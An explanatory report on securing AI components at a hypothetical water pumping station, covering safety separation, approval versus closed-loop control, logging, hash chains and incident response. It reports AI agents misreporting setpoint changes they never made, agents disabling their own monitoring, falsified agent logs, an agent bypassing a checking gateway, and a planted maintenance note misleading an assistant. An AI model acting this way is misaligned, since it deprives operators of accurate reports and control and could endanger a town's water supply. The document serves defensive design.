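A safety system can stop dangerous pressure whatever caused it, unless the same fault has also disabled the safety system. If the safety system shared the PLC's pressure sensor and that sensor began to read 3 bar too low, the PLC would speed up the pumps until the reading returned to 4 bar, when the true pressure would be 7 bar. The safety system would also read 4 bar and do nothing. With its own sensor, it would detect the high pressure and stop the pumps.

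Networks and accounts need the same separation. The zero trust guide recommends isolating safety systems from control systems, and lists Trisis, malware that targeted safety equipment, among past threats. An AI component can receive a one-way copy of the safety system's status, but it should not be able to change the shutdown pressure, bypass a sensor or restart the pumps after a shutdown. CISA and its co-authors say that if a plant detects an intruder on its safety network, shutting down may limit the harm to financial loss.

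Shutting down a waterworks also does harm, because stopping the pumps protects the pipes but leaves the town with only the water already in storage. An attacker who wants to cut off the supply might try to trigger the safety system, so the station still needs command limits that make a shutdown unlikely.

### Human approval or closed-loop control

In closed-loop control, which CISA and its partners advise plants to limit, an AI component changes the process without waiting for a person.

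The best argument for human approval is that operators know things that sensors don't measure. They may know that a crew is repairing a main or that firefighters are about to draw water. Approval also takes little time when decisions are rare. If the station changes its setpoint twice a day, an operator can spend five minutes checking each change properly.

The best argument for closed-loop control is that plants already trust PLCs to correct a pump's speed without anyone approving each change. Engineers accept this because they have tested the controller and know its limits, and they could come to trust a learned controller in a similar way within a narrow range. Some processes also need corrections too often for a person to approve each one. If a model proposed a change every minute, an operator would have to review 480 requests in an eight-hour shift. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would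 take four hours, and approval fatigue would probably set in long before the shift ended.

The ENEOS distillation column was probably such a process. But the AI controller's published steam saving is relative to manual control, not to the six months when operators approved its recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on removing the approval step.

Closed-loop control carries out bad commands faster as well as good ones. The station's rate limit would give an operator some time to step in. If the operator took five minutes to notice a wrong change, the setpoint would have moved by 1 bar. The agencies also suggest intermediate designs in which AI acts alone until it reaches a threshold or a second sensor disagrees, and then waits for a person.

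Operators can lose their skills under both arrangements. An operator who approves good recommendations for years may stop working out the answer independently, although the agencies argue that human oversight keeps staff in practice for emergencies. Closed-loop control probably carries the greater risk, because new staff might never learn to do the job by hand. Either way, the plant has to schedule manual practice.

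It can be unfair to blame an operator who approved a change with 30 seconds to decide and no way to check the proposal, even though having a named person accept each change seems to make accountability clear. With closed-loop control, more of the responsibility falls on the engineers and managers who set the limits, authorised the system and had time to test it. According to CISA and its partners, people remain responsible for safety in both cases, and the plant should define their roles before an incident.

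Approval is the better choice for the pumping station because automating two decisions a day would save little work. Closed-loop control is easier to justify where corrections are frequent and small, a person has time to intervene, and ordinary controls can take over immediately.

### Falling back to ordinary control

The agencies want any AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They advise plants to set thresholds for this in advance. The station might use the following ones, which are illustrative:

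| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The fault-detection model sends no status signal for one minute | A conventional vibration alarm takes over |
| The checking program rejects three of the assistant's proposals in an hour | The station suspends the assistant until an engineer has examined it |
| Two pressure sensors disagree by more than 0.3 bar | The station blocks AI proposals and sends a technician |
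| Someone logs in to an AI component's computer outside an agreed session | Staff disconnect the computer and compare the PLC's program with an approved copy |
| SCADA or the network fails | The PLC continues to hold the pressure on its own |
| The PLC fails, or staff no longer trust its program | A crew runs the pumps by hand |

When the station suspends the assistant, the PLC could hold the last setpoint or return to a standard one. Holding it avoids a sudden change but would keep a harmful value in place. A gradual return to the standard 4 bar is safer here and takes ten minutes from 6 bar. A person should then decide when to reconnect the assistant, because an automatic restart could switch a faulty component on and off repeatedly.

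The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. The zero trust guide recommends designing each network zone to run without outside connections. If the PLC needed an office server to confirm an operator's password, disconnecting the office network during an attack could lock operators out.

### Rehearsing the fallback

Turning off an AI component is fairly easy to rehearse. The station could turn it off for one shift a month and check that the operators can still choose a night-time pressure and spot a failing pump. Next, it could disconnect the plant from the offices on a quiet day. Running the pumps by hand is riskier, so the crew might practise on one pump while the PLC controls the other. CISA and its co-authors recommend reviewing incident plans at least quarterly and testing them at least yearly. The plans should name who may disconnect which systems, and operators should help decide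 how long each function can run in isolation.

Many plants don't know how long they could run by hand. Zorz reports that in the 2026 SANS survey, 15% of respondents said they could do so safely for more than 48 hours, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% did not know. The question was about losing SCADA or a DCS, which is much worse than losing an AI component. The figures matter for AI when an intruder uses the component to reach those systems, or when staff can no longer do the work they have handed over to the AI.

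Security leaders were more confident. When SANS asked what would happen if attackers fully compromised their business IT, 38% of leaders expected the plant to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% expected to manage temporarily by hand. None expected production to suffer. The two sets of answers don't directly contradict each other, because the leaders were a smaller group answering a different question. But Jason Christopher, the survey's author, wrote that an untested assumption doesn't count as a capability, and only 14% of the leaders reported routine technical testing.

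Rehearsals often leave out the people who would do the manual work. The leaders said that their exercises required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and had made cyber resilience a full part of their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These are self-assessments, and the difference may arise because better-run companies test more.

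Staffing can be the hardest part of a long manual operation. Keeping two people at the pumping station for 48 hours in 12-hour shifts would mean filling eight shifts with people who know how to run the pumps without a screen. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

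## What should be logged, and how can the logs be kept trustworthy?

Several of the pumping station's fallback rules depend on good records. Staff can suspend the assistant after three rejected proposals in an hour only if a program counts the rejections, and they can respond to a login outside an agreed session only if the computer records logins.

In their AI guidance, CISA and its partners ask plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components. They also ask for access logs and network-flow logs for the computers that run AI, and a record of which device and account sends data out of the plant.

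### Five kinds of record

| Record | Question it answers | Example at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who or what connected, when, from where, and what did it read or change? | The maintenance model's account read last night's historian copy |
| Decision log | What did the AI component produce, from which inputs and model version, and what happened to the output? | The assistant proposed 5 bar, and an operator approved it |
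| Configuration-change log | Who changed a model, limit, permission or controller program, and what was the old value? | An engineer replaced version 3 of the fault-detection model with version 4 |
| Network-flow records | Which computers exchanged data, when, and how much? | The assistant's server sent 40 MB to an unfamiliar address |
| Process history | What did the sensors measure? | The pressure fell from 4 bar to 3.6 in two minutes |

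Suppose a supplier's engineer updates a pump fault-detection model and also raises its alarm threshold. The access log shows that the engineer's account was connected from 10:02 to 10:47. Only the configuration-change log shows the old and new thresholds. The decision log shows fewer alarms from then on, and the process history shows whether the pumps' vibration fell. Investigators therefore read these sources together. *A 12-Step Process for Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) Forensics* (2026) gives the example of combining PLC logs, sensor data, gateway records and SCADA events.

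### What each entry should contain

ASD's ACSC's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from eight other countries, takes its baseline for ordinary computers from US government rules. The baseline includes an accurate timestamp, the device, the network addresses, the user, the command and a unique event number. An AI component also needs fields that let engineers reconstruct a decision:

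| Field | What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The time from a shared, synchronised source | Putting events from different devices in order |
| Identity | The human, machine or AI account, and the person an AI was acting for | Telling an operator's actions from the assistant's |
| Source | The computer and its network address | Noticing a valid account in the wrong place |
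| Action | The command or query, with the tag and value | Knowing exactly what the component tried to do |
| Inputs | The request, readings and documents used, or references to stored copies | Finding a bad reading or a hostile note |
| Output | The alarm, estimate or proposal, word for word | Separating a model's error from a later alteration |
| Model and data version | The model file, its settings, and the data it learned from or searched | Repeating the decision with the same version |
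| Approval | Who accepted or refused, when, and which value they saw | Checking that a person really decided |
| Result | What the equipment did, according to SCADA | Spotting a command that never took effect |

Logging the output is especially important for language models, because the same question may not produce the same answer again. The log can also include the assistant's stated reasons, but engineers should check these, because the agents at the Korean air-drying plant reported setpoint changes they had never made.

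*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman et al., 2026), a draft internet standard, contains a similar list for AI agents in general. The July 2026 version requires logs to record seven kinds of information, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the action it requested and the decision on that request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has since adopted the draft and continued it under another name.

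Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this list requires logging the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. At the pumping station, a record that the assistant asked to change the pressure and was refused could meet the draft's minimum even if it omitted the requested value of 9 bar.

### Why the AI needs its own identity

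CISA and its partners want the AI's identity in the logs to be distinct from the usual identifiers for people and machines. If the assistant worked through an operator's account, the log would show that the operator had proposed 9 bar. The operator could not prove otherwise, and a person who had entered a dangerous value could blame the assistant.

Zhao describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An email gateway shows that an agent's account sent four messages, but the agent's own log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The records can't show which explanation is right.

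A separate account also lets staff suspend the assistant without locking out an operator. The account should keep the same name when the model changes, with the version in its own field, so that engineers can follow one component over several years. The account also needs its own credentials, because if the assistant's software merely writes "assistant" into each entry, any program that can write to the log can do the same.

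The identity field should record who or what prompted a request. When an operator asks the assistant for a lower night-time pressure, the entry should list both the operator and the assistant. If the assistant starts a task on a schedule, the entry should list the schedule, not whoever is on shift.

### A complete entry for a rejected proposal

In the earlier example, the assistant proposed raising the setpoint from 4 bar to 9, above the limit of 6. The checking program could record the event like this. The values are invented and the two hashes are shortened. The section on hash chains below explains the hashes.

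```json
{
  "record_number": 48213,
  "request_id": "SP-1117-03",
  "time": "2026-11-17T14:32:07.412Z",
  "written_by": "setpoint-checker",
  "identity": "ai:control-room-assistant",
  "acting_for": "human:operator-07",
  "source": "assistant server, 10.20.3.15",
  "action": "write 9.0 bar to tag PROPOSED_PRESSURE",
  "inputs": ["operator question 8841",
             "maintenance note 1182, revision 2",
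             "historian copy up to 14:30:00Z"],
  "inputs_reported_by": "assistant software",
  "output": "Proposed pressure setpoint: 9.0 bar",
  "model_version": "assistant model 4.1, instructions 17",
  "data_version": "document library 2026-10",
  "rules_version": "pressure limits 12",
  "decision": "rejected: above daytime maximum of 6.0 bar",
  "approval": "not requested",
  "result": "setpoint still 4.0 bar in SCADA; operator alerted",
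  "previous_hash": "5e0c...91",
  "hash": "b7d2...3a"
}
```

The format is JSON, which ASD's ACSC gives as an example of a structured format that makes logs easier to search and compare. The "Z" indicates that the time is in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so clock changes for summer time can't create a missing or repeated hour.

The approval field reads "not requested" because the program rejected the value before an operator saw it. An empty field could also mean that an operator ignored the request or that the software failed to record an answer.

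The checking program can record the sender, the value and its own decision directly, but it depends on the assistant's software for the list of what the assistant read. The log entry identifies the software as the source of that list. Engineers can compare the list with the document library's access log. If revision 2 of the maintenance note contains a hostile instruction, the library's change log should show which account added it.

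### When the equipment logs very little

Many controllers can't produce such an entry, and ASD's ACSC warns that too much logging could interfere with their operation. The guide suggests recording the network traffic to and from these controllers instead.

A plant can log network commands to a PLC by having a network switch send a copy of the traffic to a separate recorder. The recorder sends nothing to the PLC, so it can't delay a command. If the traffic uses Modbus without encryption, the copy shows which computer wrote which value to the PLC. It doesn't show who was at the computer, and it misses changes made through a laptop plugged directly into the PLC. A busy switch may also drop some of the copied messages.

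An older PLC may have one "engineer" login that everyone shares, so its log doesn't show which engineer used it. If everyone has to connect through the jump host with a personal account, reviewers can identify the person from the jump host's log. This works best if only one person at a time can open a session to the PLC.

Control rooms often have a shared login so that operators can act at once in an emergency. The station could leave the screen open to everyone on shift but require a personal code to approve one of the assistant's proposals. An emergency stop would need no code.

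If devices' clocks show different times, their combined log can show events in the wrong order. Suppose an operator approves a change at 14:32 and the PLC applies it ten seconds later, but the PLC's clock is three minutes slow. The log will show the change about three minutes before its approval, making it look like an unauthorised command. A clock that loses one second a day will be about six minutes slow after a year.

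ASD's ACSC recommends that all systems use one trustworthy time source, with others as backups, and that time signals travel only from the office network to the plant. The station should have a backup clock on site, because its systems have to keep working when staff disconnect the office network. If a PLC can't synchronise its clock, a technician can measure and record the error every month so that investigators can correct the logged times later.

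### How much data the station has to store

Suppose the station records 200 measurements a second and each takes up 16 bytes.

- One second: 200 × 16 = 3,200 bytes
- One day: 3,200 × 86,400 = about 276 MB
- One year: 276.48 MB × 365 = about 101 GB

Its computers also record 5,000 access events a day at 500 bytes each. This comes to 2.5 MB a day, or about 0.9 GB a year. The process history is therefore about 110 times as large as the access log. Two other kinds of record, with equally illustrative sizes, can take up much more space than the access log:

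| Record | Assumption | One year | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | 5,000 events a day, 500 bytes each | 0.9 GB | 1.4 GB |
| Every output of the fault-detection model | 5 a second, 500 bytes each | 79 GB | 118 GB |
| Process history | 200 measurements a second, 16 bytes each | 101 GB | 151 GB |
| Full copy of network traffic | Average of 1 megabit a second | 3.9 TB | 5.9 TB |

An ordinary 1 TB disk could hold almost ten years of process history, so disk space is rarely a reason to discard it. Sending the data elsewhere can be harder. A remote station's radio link might carry 9,600 bits (1,200 bytes) a second, less than half of what the measurements alone would need. A day's access log would take about 35 minutes to send, so the station could forward it and keep the full process history on site.

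In a fictional example about a generator, CISA and its partners limit data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth. A slow link that also carries operators' commands may need a much lower limit, and it should give those commands priority over log data.

### What to thin out and how long to keep the rest

Process measurements change slowly most of the time, so the station can summarise older ones. Keeping each sensor's lowest, average and highest value for every minute would reduce storage from 101 GB a year to about 5 GB (assuming one measurement a second from each of 200 sensors and 16 bytes for each stored value). The summary would still show that the pressure briefly reached 6.5 bar, but not whether this happened before or after a valve closed in the same minute.

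The station should keep every entry in the access log. Keeping only one in ten would save about 0.8 GB a year, but if a single entry showed an intruder's login, the station would have a 90% chance of losing it. The station should also log every configuration change and setpoint proposal, since these are even rarer than access events.

The fault-detection model falls in between. In an example about predictive maintenance, where outputs may be infrequent, CISA and its partners suggest logging all of an AI system's operating data. For a model that produces five outputs a second, the station could keep every alarm and version change but only a summary of each minute's normal outputs. It could also save ten minutes of full process data around each alarm, which would take 1.9 MB per alarm, or about 1 GB a year at 544 alarms a year, as in the earlier calculation of false alarms. The model's own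 current and vibration readings would need more space if they are taken several times a second.

The retention period should reflect how long an intruder can stay hidden. ASD's ACSC notes that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months and that some malware stays on a network for 70 to 200 days before it causes obvious harm. Default periods are often too short, and many systems overwrite their oldest records when storage is full. The station could keep three months of logs on a fast, searchable system and at least another 15 months on cheaper storage. Laws may require longer periods for some records.

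An attacker can exploit automatic overwriting to erase the record of the original break-in. If the station reserves 1 GB for access records, that space normally lasts 400 days, but an intruder who generates 1,000 failed logins a second can fill it in about 33 minutes. Sending each entry to another computer promptly protects the older records, and a sudden flood of entries should raise an alarm.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

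A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code of fixed length. Even a small change to the record produces a different code, called its *hash*. In a hash chain, the calculation for each new record includes the hash of the record before it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that language models control, builds its decision log this way. In simplified form:

new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

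Here H is the hash function. In a toy version, H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the proposed pressure in tenths of a bar, and keeps the last two digits. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

| Record | Proposed pressure | Original hash | Hash after an intruder changes 9.0 bar to 5.0 and rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 bar | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 9.0 bar | 7 × 40 + 90 = 370, so 70 | 7 × 40 + 50 = 330, so 30 |
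| 3 | 4.5 bar | 7 × 70 + 45 = 535, so 35 | 7 × 30 + 45 = 255, so 55 |

If the intruder changes only the pressure in record 2, its stored hash of 70 no longer matches the recalculated value of 30. If the intruder corrects that hash as well, record 3 no longer matches. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from record 2 onwards, and the new chain will pass every check. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, but that wouldn't prevent the rebuilding. Nobody has published a practical way to create a different record with the same SHA-256 hash, but the intruder doesn't need one, because they can calculate new hashes for the altered chain. An ordinary computer could probably recalculate a year of the station's access log in seconds.

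The solution is to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder can't change it. If the station had stored the original hash, 35, on another system, comparing it with the rebuilt chain's 55 would reveal the tampering. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' requests and logs each decision in a hash chain. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough privileges can rewrite the whole database, and that the operator can detect this only with a hash stored elsewhere.

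Storing a hash elsewhere protects only the records logged up to that point. *AuthGuard-R* suggests storing one after every privileged action in a high-risk system. With 5,000 access events a day, storing a hash every hour would leave an average of about 208 records unprotected just before each new hash. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hourly hashes would add only 768 bytes a day, which even the slow radio link could carry. The station could also send a hash immediately after each setpoint proposal.

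A stored hash shows that someone changed the log but can't restore the original, so the station also needs a second copy of the records.

### Keeping logs beyond the component's reach

An AI component should be able to add entries to a log but not change or delete them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An intruder who takes over a component's computer has an even clearer reason to tamper with the logs.

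ASD's ACSC recommends storing logs on a separate or segmented network, backing them up, and letting only staff with a justified need change or delete them. At the pumping station, each component would send its entries to a log server that accepts new records and rejects all other requests. Neither the components' accounts nor the suppliers who maintain the components would have any other rights on that server.

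Append-only storage adds another barrier by allowing new records but preventing anyone from changing or deleting old ones, usually until a set date. Its protection depends on who runs it, because an administrator may be able to replace the disk or switch off the restriction. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that when a company runs append-only logs within its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company. The paper proposes storing hashes on a blockchain and lists trusted timestamping services as an alternative.

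A small waterworks may have one technician who runs the plant's computers, the log server and the backups. It could send hashes of its logs to a neighbouring utility, or print one each day and lock it in a safe. Either method is cheap and would make it much harder for one person to rewrite the logs unnoticed.

The log server will sometimes be unreachable. The PLC must keep running the pumps when this happens, because a logging fault should not cut off a town's water. The assistant is less essential, so the station could block its proposals until logging resumes. Each component should store its entries locally during the interruption and number them in order. A missing number would reveal a lost entry, and a regular "still running" message would help staff distinguish a component with nothing to log from one that has stopped logging.

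### Why an unchanged log may still be wrong

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident logs, protects the events that reach the recorder but explicitly doesn't aim to ensure that every event reaches it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem with programming agents. They altered the software that runs one agent so that it kept a false record of its own work. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The software's hash chain passed its check in all 28 cases, because the records had been false from the start.

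Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran another agent program, SWE-agent, without modifying it. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the saved record lacked tool calls the model had made, because the software had rejected those calls without recording them or the rejections. Plant operators would want both recorded, since a series of rejected commands may be the first sign of a hostile instruction.

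The team then kept a second record outside the agent's software, at the point where messages pass to and from the model. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a related test, human readers who saw only the agent's record identified 37% of altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones. The experiments involved software tasks, so the exact rates may not apply to a plant, but a plant has the same reason to keep a second record.

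At the pumping station, the assistant's software logs what it proposed, the checking program logs what it received, and SCADA logs what an operator approved and what happened to the setpoint. Once a day, a script could compare these logs by request number and report any proposal or setpoint change that appears in only some of them. The script should look for entries missing from the other logs as well as from the assistant's, since a false entry in the assistant's log would have no match in the others.

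The approval record should come from SCADA for the same reason. Zhao distinguishes a confirmation logged by an agent's own interface from an approval recorded by a separate system for that exact action. Even a sound approval record can't show whether the operator understood the proposal.

A second record covers only the actions that pass through the system keeping it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log would have missed the action even if nobody had tampered with it. If the assistant had a second route to the PLC, its commands could bypass the checking program and that program's log, but a passive copy of the PLC's network traffic would still show them.

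### Keeping the logs confidential

Detailed logs also help intruders by showing which computers control the pumps and which accounts can change a setpoint. ASD's ACSC advises giving users access only to the logs they need for their work and encrypting logs on their way to storage. It also recommends logging who opens the central log store.

Logs should never contain access tokens or passwords. An access token, the digital pass that a program presents to another system, may still be valid when an intruder finds it in a log. Kasselman and co-authors recommend recording the token's identifier or hash instead. Passwords can end up in logs because people sometimes type them into the username field by mistake.

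Questions to the assistant can contain personal information, such as a remark about a colleague's illness. The station may later have to delete such text, but removing the whole record would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* encrypts sensitive contents and can erase them while leaving the rest of the record in place. This works if the chain includes a hash of the encrypted contents rather than the contents themselves. The station should avoid erasing text it still needs for explaining a decision.

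Logs can also pass on an attack, because a complete log contains any hostile instruction the assistant read. A language model that summarises logs therefore needs the same separation from plant controls as one that reads email.

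## What can logs reveal during an incident, and what do they miss?

Even complete, tamper-evident logs are useful only if someone can work out from them what happened. Suppose the pumping station's second pump starts at 14:01 on a weekday. One pump can normally hold the pressure at that hour, and the operator who came on shift at 14:00 doesn't know why the second is running.

The PLC starts pump 2 when pump 1 is at full speed and still can't reach the setpoint. The town may need more water, so an engineer first checks the flow in the process history. A burst main or a large fire would increase the flow sharply, but it has risen only slightly.

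### Building the timeline

The engineer then collects entries from the separate logs and sorts them by time:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:21 | Document library's access log | A contractor's account logs in from an address it has not used before |
| 13:27 | Document library's change log | The same account adds revision 3 to maintenance note 1190 |
| 13:55 | Decision log | An operator asks the assistant what pressure to use this afternoon, and the assistant reads the note |
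| 13:56 | Decision log | The assistant proposes 5 bar, which the checking program passes as within the limits |
| 13:58 | SCADA approval record | The operator approves 5 bar at the control-room workstation |
| 13:58 to 14:03 | Process history | The setpoint rises from 4 bar to 5 at 0.2 bar a minute |
| 14:01 | PLC event log | Pump 2 starts |

The PLC's clock is three minutes slow, so the engineer corrected its entry from 13:58 to 14:01. The uncorrected time would have made the entry look like a direct command to the pump.

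Two other records are useful because they contain nothing unusual. The configuration-change log lists no recent change to the PLC's program, the limits or the models. The copy of the PLC's network traffic contains no command from an unexpected computer.

According to revision 3 of the note, a crew is testing a main on high ground and needs 5 bar until 18:00. The revision contains no instructions for the assistant, so a search for suspicious instructions would miss it. The engineer phones the contractor, whose staff say they planned no test and nobody there edited the note. The engineer can identify the account from the logs, but needs the phone call to learn that someone else probably used it.

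The immediate cause was therefore that someone, probably an intruder with a contractor's password, had misled the assistant. The operator also approved the change without checking that the test was real. Investigators who stopped at the first plausible explanation would have blamed the operator and left the intruder's access in place.

### Telling five explanations apart

Other causes could have started the same pump. Each would leave a different trace:

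| Explanation | How it could start pump 2 | Record that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Sends a command directly to the PLC | The traffic copy contains a command with no matching proposal or approval |
| Misled assistant | Proposes a higher pressure, which an operator approves | The decision log lists a document with a false statement or hostile instruction |
| Drifting model | The fault-detection model wrongly reports a fault in pump 1, so an operator switches to pump 2 | The decision log shows more and more alarms from an unchanged model, while a separate vibration measurement stays normal |
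| Faulty sensor | The PLC's pressure sensor reads too low, so the PLC adds a pump | In the process history, this sensor disagrees with the safety system's own sensor |
| Operator's mistake | Types 5 bar instead of 4 | SCADA's access log shows the operator's account entering the value, with no proposal before it |

The engineer should compare the two pressure sensors first. This takes seconds, and if the PLC's sensor reads too low, the true pressure may be rising towards 7 bar, where the safety system stops the pumps. Drift takes much longer to establish because it shows up only over weeks of alarms. The engineer also has to compare the model with its approved copy, since tampering could produce the same pattern.

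An operator's mistake is hardest to distinguish from a change made by an intruder who has the operator's password. The SCADA system would record the same account and value in both cases. The address of the computer used helps if the intruder worked from a different one. Otherwise, an engineer has to check the shift roster and ask the operator.

### Responding before the cause is known

The investigation may take days, but the station has to respond within minutes. CISA and its partners advise plants to add AI failures, including ways to bypass or replace an AI system, to their existing safety and incident plans. At the station, the plan could have six steps:

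1. Make the process safe. The operator returns the setpoint to 4 bar, which takes five minutes at the permitted rate, and checks the tank level. Pump 2 should then stop by itself.
2. Cut the AI component's write access. An administrator blocks the assistant's account from the "proposed pressure" tag, and suspends the contractor's account once the timeline points to it.
3. Move to the fallback. The PLC keeps holding the pressure, and operators choose setpoints without the assistant.
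4. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the model, its memory and the documents it used, as well as the logs.
5. Restore a known-good version of whatever the attacker changed.
6. Decide when to reconnect the component, and in what role.

In step 2, the block has to be in SCADA or the gateway. Switching off the assistant's server instead could destroy evidence.

The plan should let the operator on shift suspend the assistant alone. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes an example table of responsibilities in which an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does the work and legal staff are consulted. The framework covers AI in general and tells organisations to adapt the table. A waterworks may have none of these people on site at night, and suspending an assistant that makes two proposals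 a day does little harm if the alarm is false.

### Preserving the model and its memory

Ordinary logs are not enough to reconstruct what an AI component did. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* lists prompts, the model's activity, its use of tools and changes to its memory as further records to capture. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that such evidence can disappear if an organisation hasn't planned to collect it.

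"Memory" can mean a computer's working memory, which holds running programs and open connections until the power goes off. It can also mean the notes that some assistants store from earlier conversations and reuse. An attacker who plants a false statement in those notes can keep misleading the assistant even after staff delete the original document. CoSAI includes separate response plans for attacks on an agent's memory.

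The station should therefore disconnect the assistant's server from the network but leave it running while staff first copy the evidence that would be lost soonest. If the server is a virtual machine, a snapshot can save its disk and working memory together. Staff then copy the conversation, stored notes, standing instructions, list of tools and exact model file. For the fault-detection model, they would copy the model file, its alarm threshold and recent sensor readings. If a vendor hosts the model, the station should call the vendor the same day, because it may replace the model or delete old conversations on a schedule.

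Staff need this list before an incident. In *Everyone Needs AIR*, Vidal, Moradpoor and Maglaras (2025) found that OT standards stress preserving evidence but don't specify what data to capture. Guidance for office systems specifies what to report but doesn't account for the constraints of a plant.

### Restoring and reconnecting

A known-good version has to predate the attack, so the latest backup may be the wrong one. It also has to be a version of whatever the attacker changed. In the example, nobody altered the assistant's model, so a reinstalled copy would read the same note and could propose 5 bar again. The station needs to restore the document library and check every other edit made from the contractor's account, since the intruder may have had the password for weeks.

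If the traffic copy had shown a direct command to the PLC, the station would have had to restore the controller too. In *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide for manufacturers, Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) work through an unauthorised command of this kind. Their response includes checking values in the historian, isolating the control network and reviewing user sessions. To recover, they reinstall the engineering software, fetch a backup of the PLC's program from protected storage, add a password and load the backup. This works only if the backup is sound, and NIST's *OT Backup Quick Start Guide* (2026) recommends making backups regularly and testing them.

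Before reconnecting the assistant, the station would replace the stolen password and require a second proof of identity for contractors. Engineers would then test the assistant on the false note and similar ones. CoSAI likewise recommends validating a model's performance and safety before putting it back into use. The assistant could first spend two weeks answering questions without permission to propose setpoints.

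Sometimes nobody finds the cause. If the component saves little work, the plant can then reasonably keep it disconnected. The decision is harder for a model that controls a process continuously, because running the process manually for a long time has its own risks.

### When restoring service destroys evidence

Steps 4 and 5 can conflict, as a case in Poland shows. On December 29, 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, covers the smaller of the two combined heat and power plants, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The case involved no AI components, but the attackers targeted the same kinds of controllers that AI components connect to.

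According to the plant's staff, the attacker put Siemens PLCs into stop mode and set a password that prevented changes. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, but no customer lost heat or electricity. The operators restored the PLCs to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage. But the reset deleted the logs on the PLCs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

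Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 a.m., but the attacker remained active in its network until about 10:10. This overlap is a good reason to cut off an attacker's access before restoring anything, although the staff didn't yet know they were dealing with an attack.

The operators made a defensible choice, since the heat supply for 50,000 people was at risk in winter. Other plants can make the choice easier by sending PLC logs to another computer as they are recorded. A spare controller also helps, because the crew can install it and keep the original for investigators. However, spares cost money, and someone has to keep their programs up to date.

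The pumping station's crew could decide whether to copy data before resetting the PLC based on how much water is in storage. If the town has six hours' supply, they can spend an hour copying data. If it has 30 minutes' supply, they should restore the pumps immediately and write down what they changed and when.

### What the Polish investigators could establish

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, so the company first assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake. It reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about similar events elsewhere that day, which the plant's own logs could not have shown.

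The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska (2026) presented the results in August. The investigators worked backwards from the damage:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which device did the attacker use inside the plant? | A WAGO controller with a mobile modem | Logs collected during the investigation. The attacker had damaged the controller, which yielded no data |
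| How did the attacker reach it? | Most likely from a wind farm, over a private mobile network | The mobile operator's logs, and matching times in the plant's logs |
| How did the attacker log in to the wind farm's mobile router? | Unknown | The router recorded successful logins, but not how the attacker got the password or whether a software flaw helped |
| Did a person or a script disable the plant's Moxa network devices? | Almost certainly a script | The timing of the requests |
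| What did the attacker do to two variable-speed drives? | Unknown | Records of connections, but not of any action |

The best evidence often came from equipment the attacker didn't control, such as the mobile operator's systems. The attacker restored the wind farm's router to factory settings, but the router's older software happened to keep an event database.

The logs also contained warnings. The attacker scanned the plant's network for industrial equipment on a Sunday, eight days before the shutdown. Failed attempts to log in to the firewall preceded the attack, and the attacker connected to three Siemens PLCs on Christmas Day. The plant's staff don't appear to have recognised these signs, since they still blamed a contractor on the day of the attack.

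### What complete logs still miss

An intruder with valid credentials leaves log entries that look like ordinary work. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how the attacker at the larger heat and power plant, like the authorised staff, logged in to a jump host with remote desktop software and connected from there to other computers. Suspicious activity earlier in the year occurred mostly during business hours. At the pumping station, the contractor's login stood out only because it came from an unfamiliar address. If the intruder had taken over the contractor's own laptop, even that clue would have been missing.

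A missing record can mean that nothing happened, that the logging failed or that someone erased the entry. In the larger Polish plant, the attacker added a firewall rule that allowed any traffic to one device and switched off logging for that traffic. The rule's name imitated that of an institution already in the configuration. Anyone who later searched the logs for traffic under the rule would have found none, but the record of the rule's creation survived. Investigators of the smaller plant found no evidence that the attacker's remote desktop attempts had succeeded, but this does not establish that they failed.

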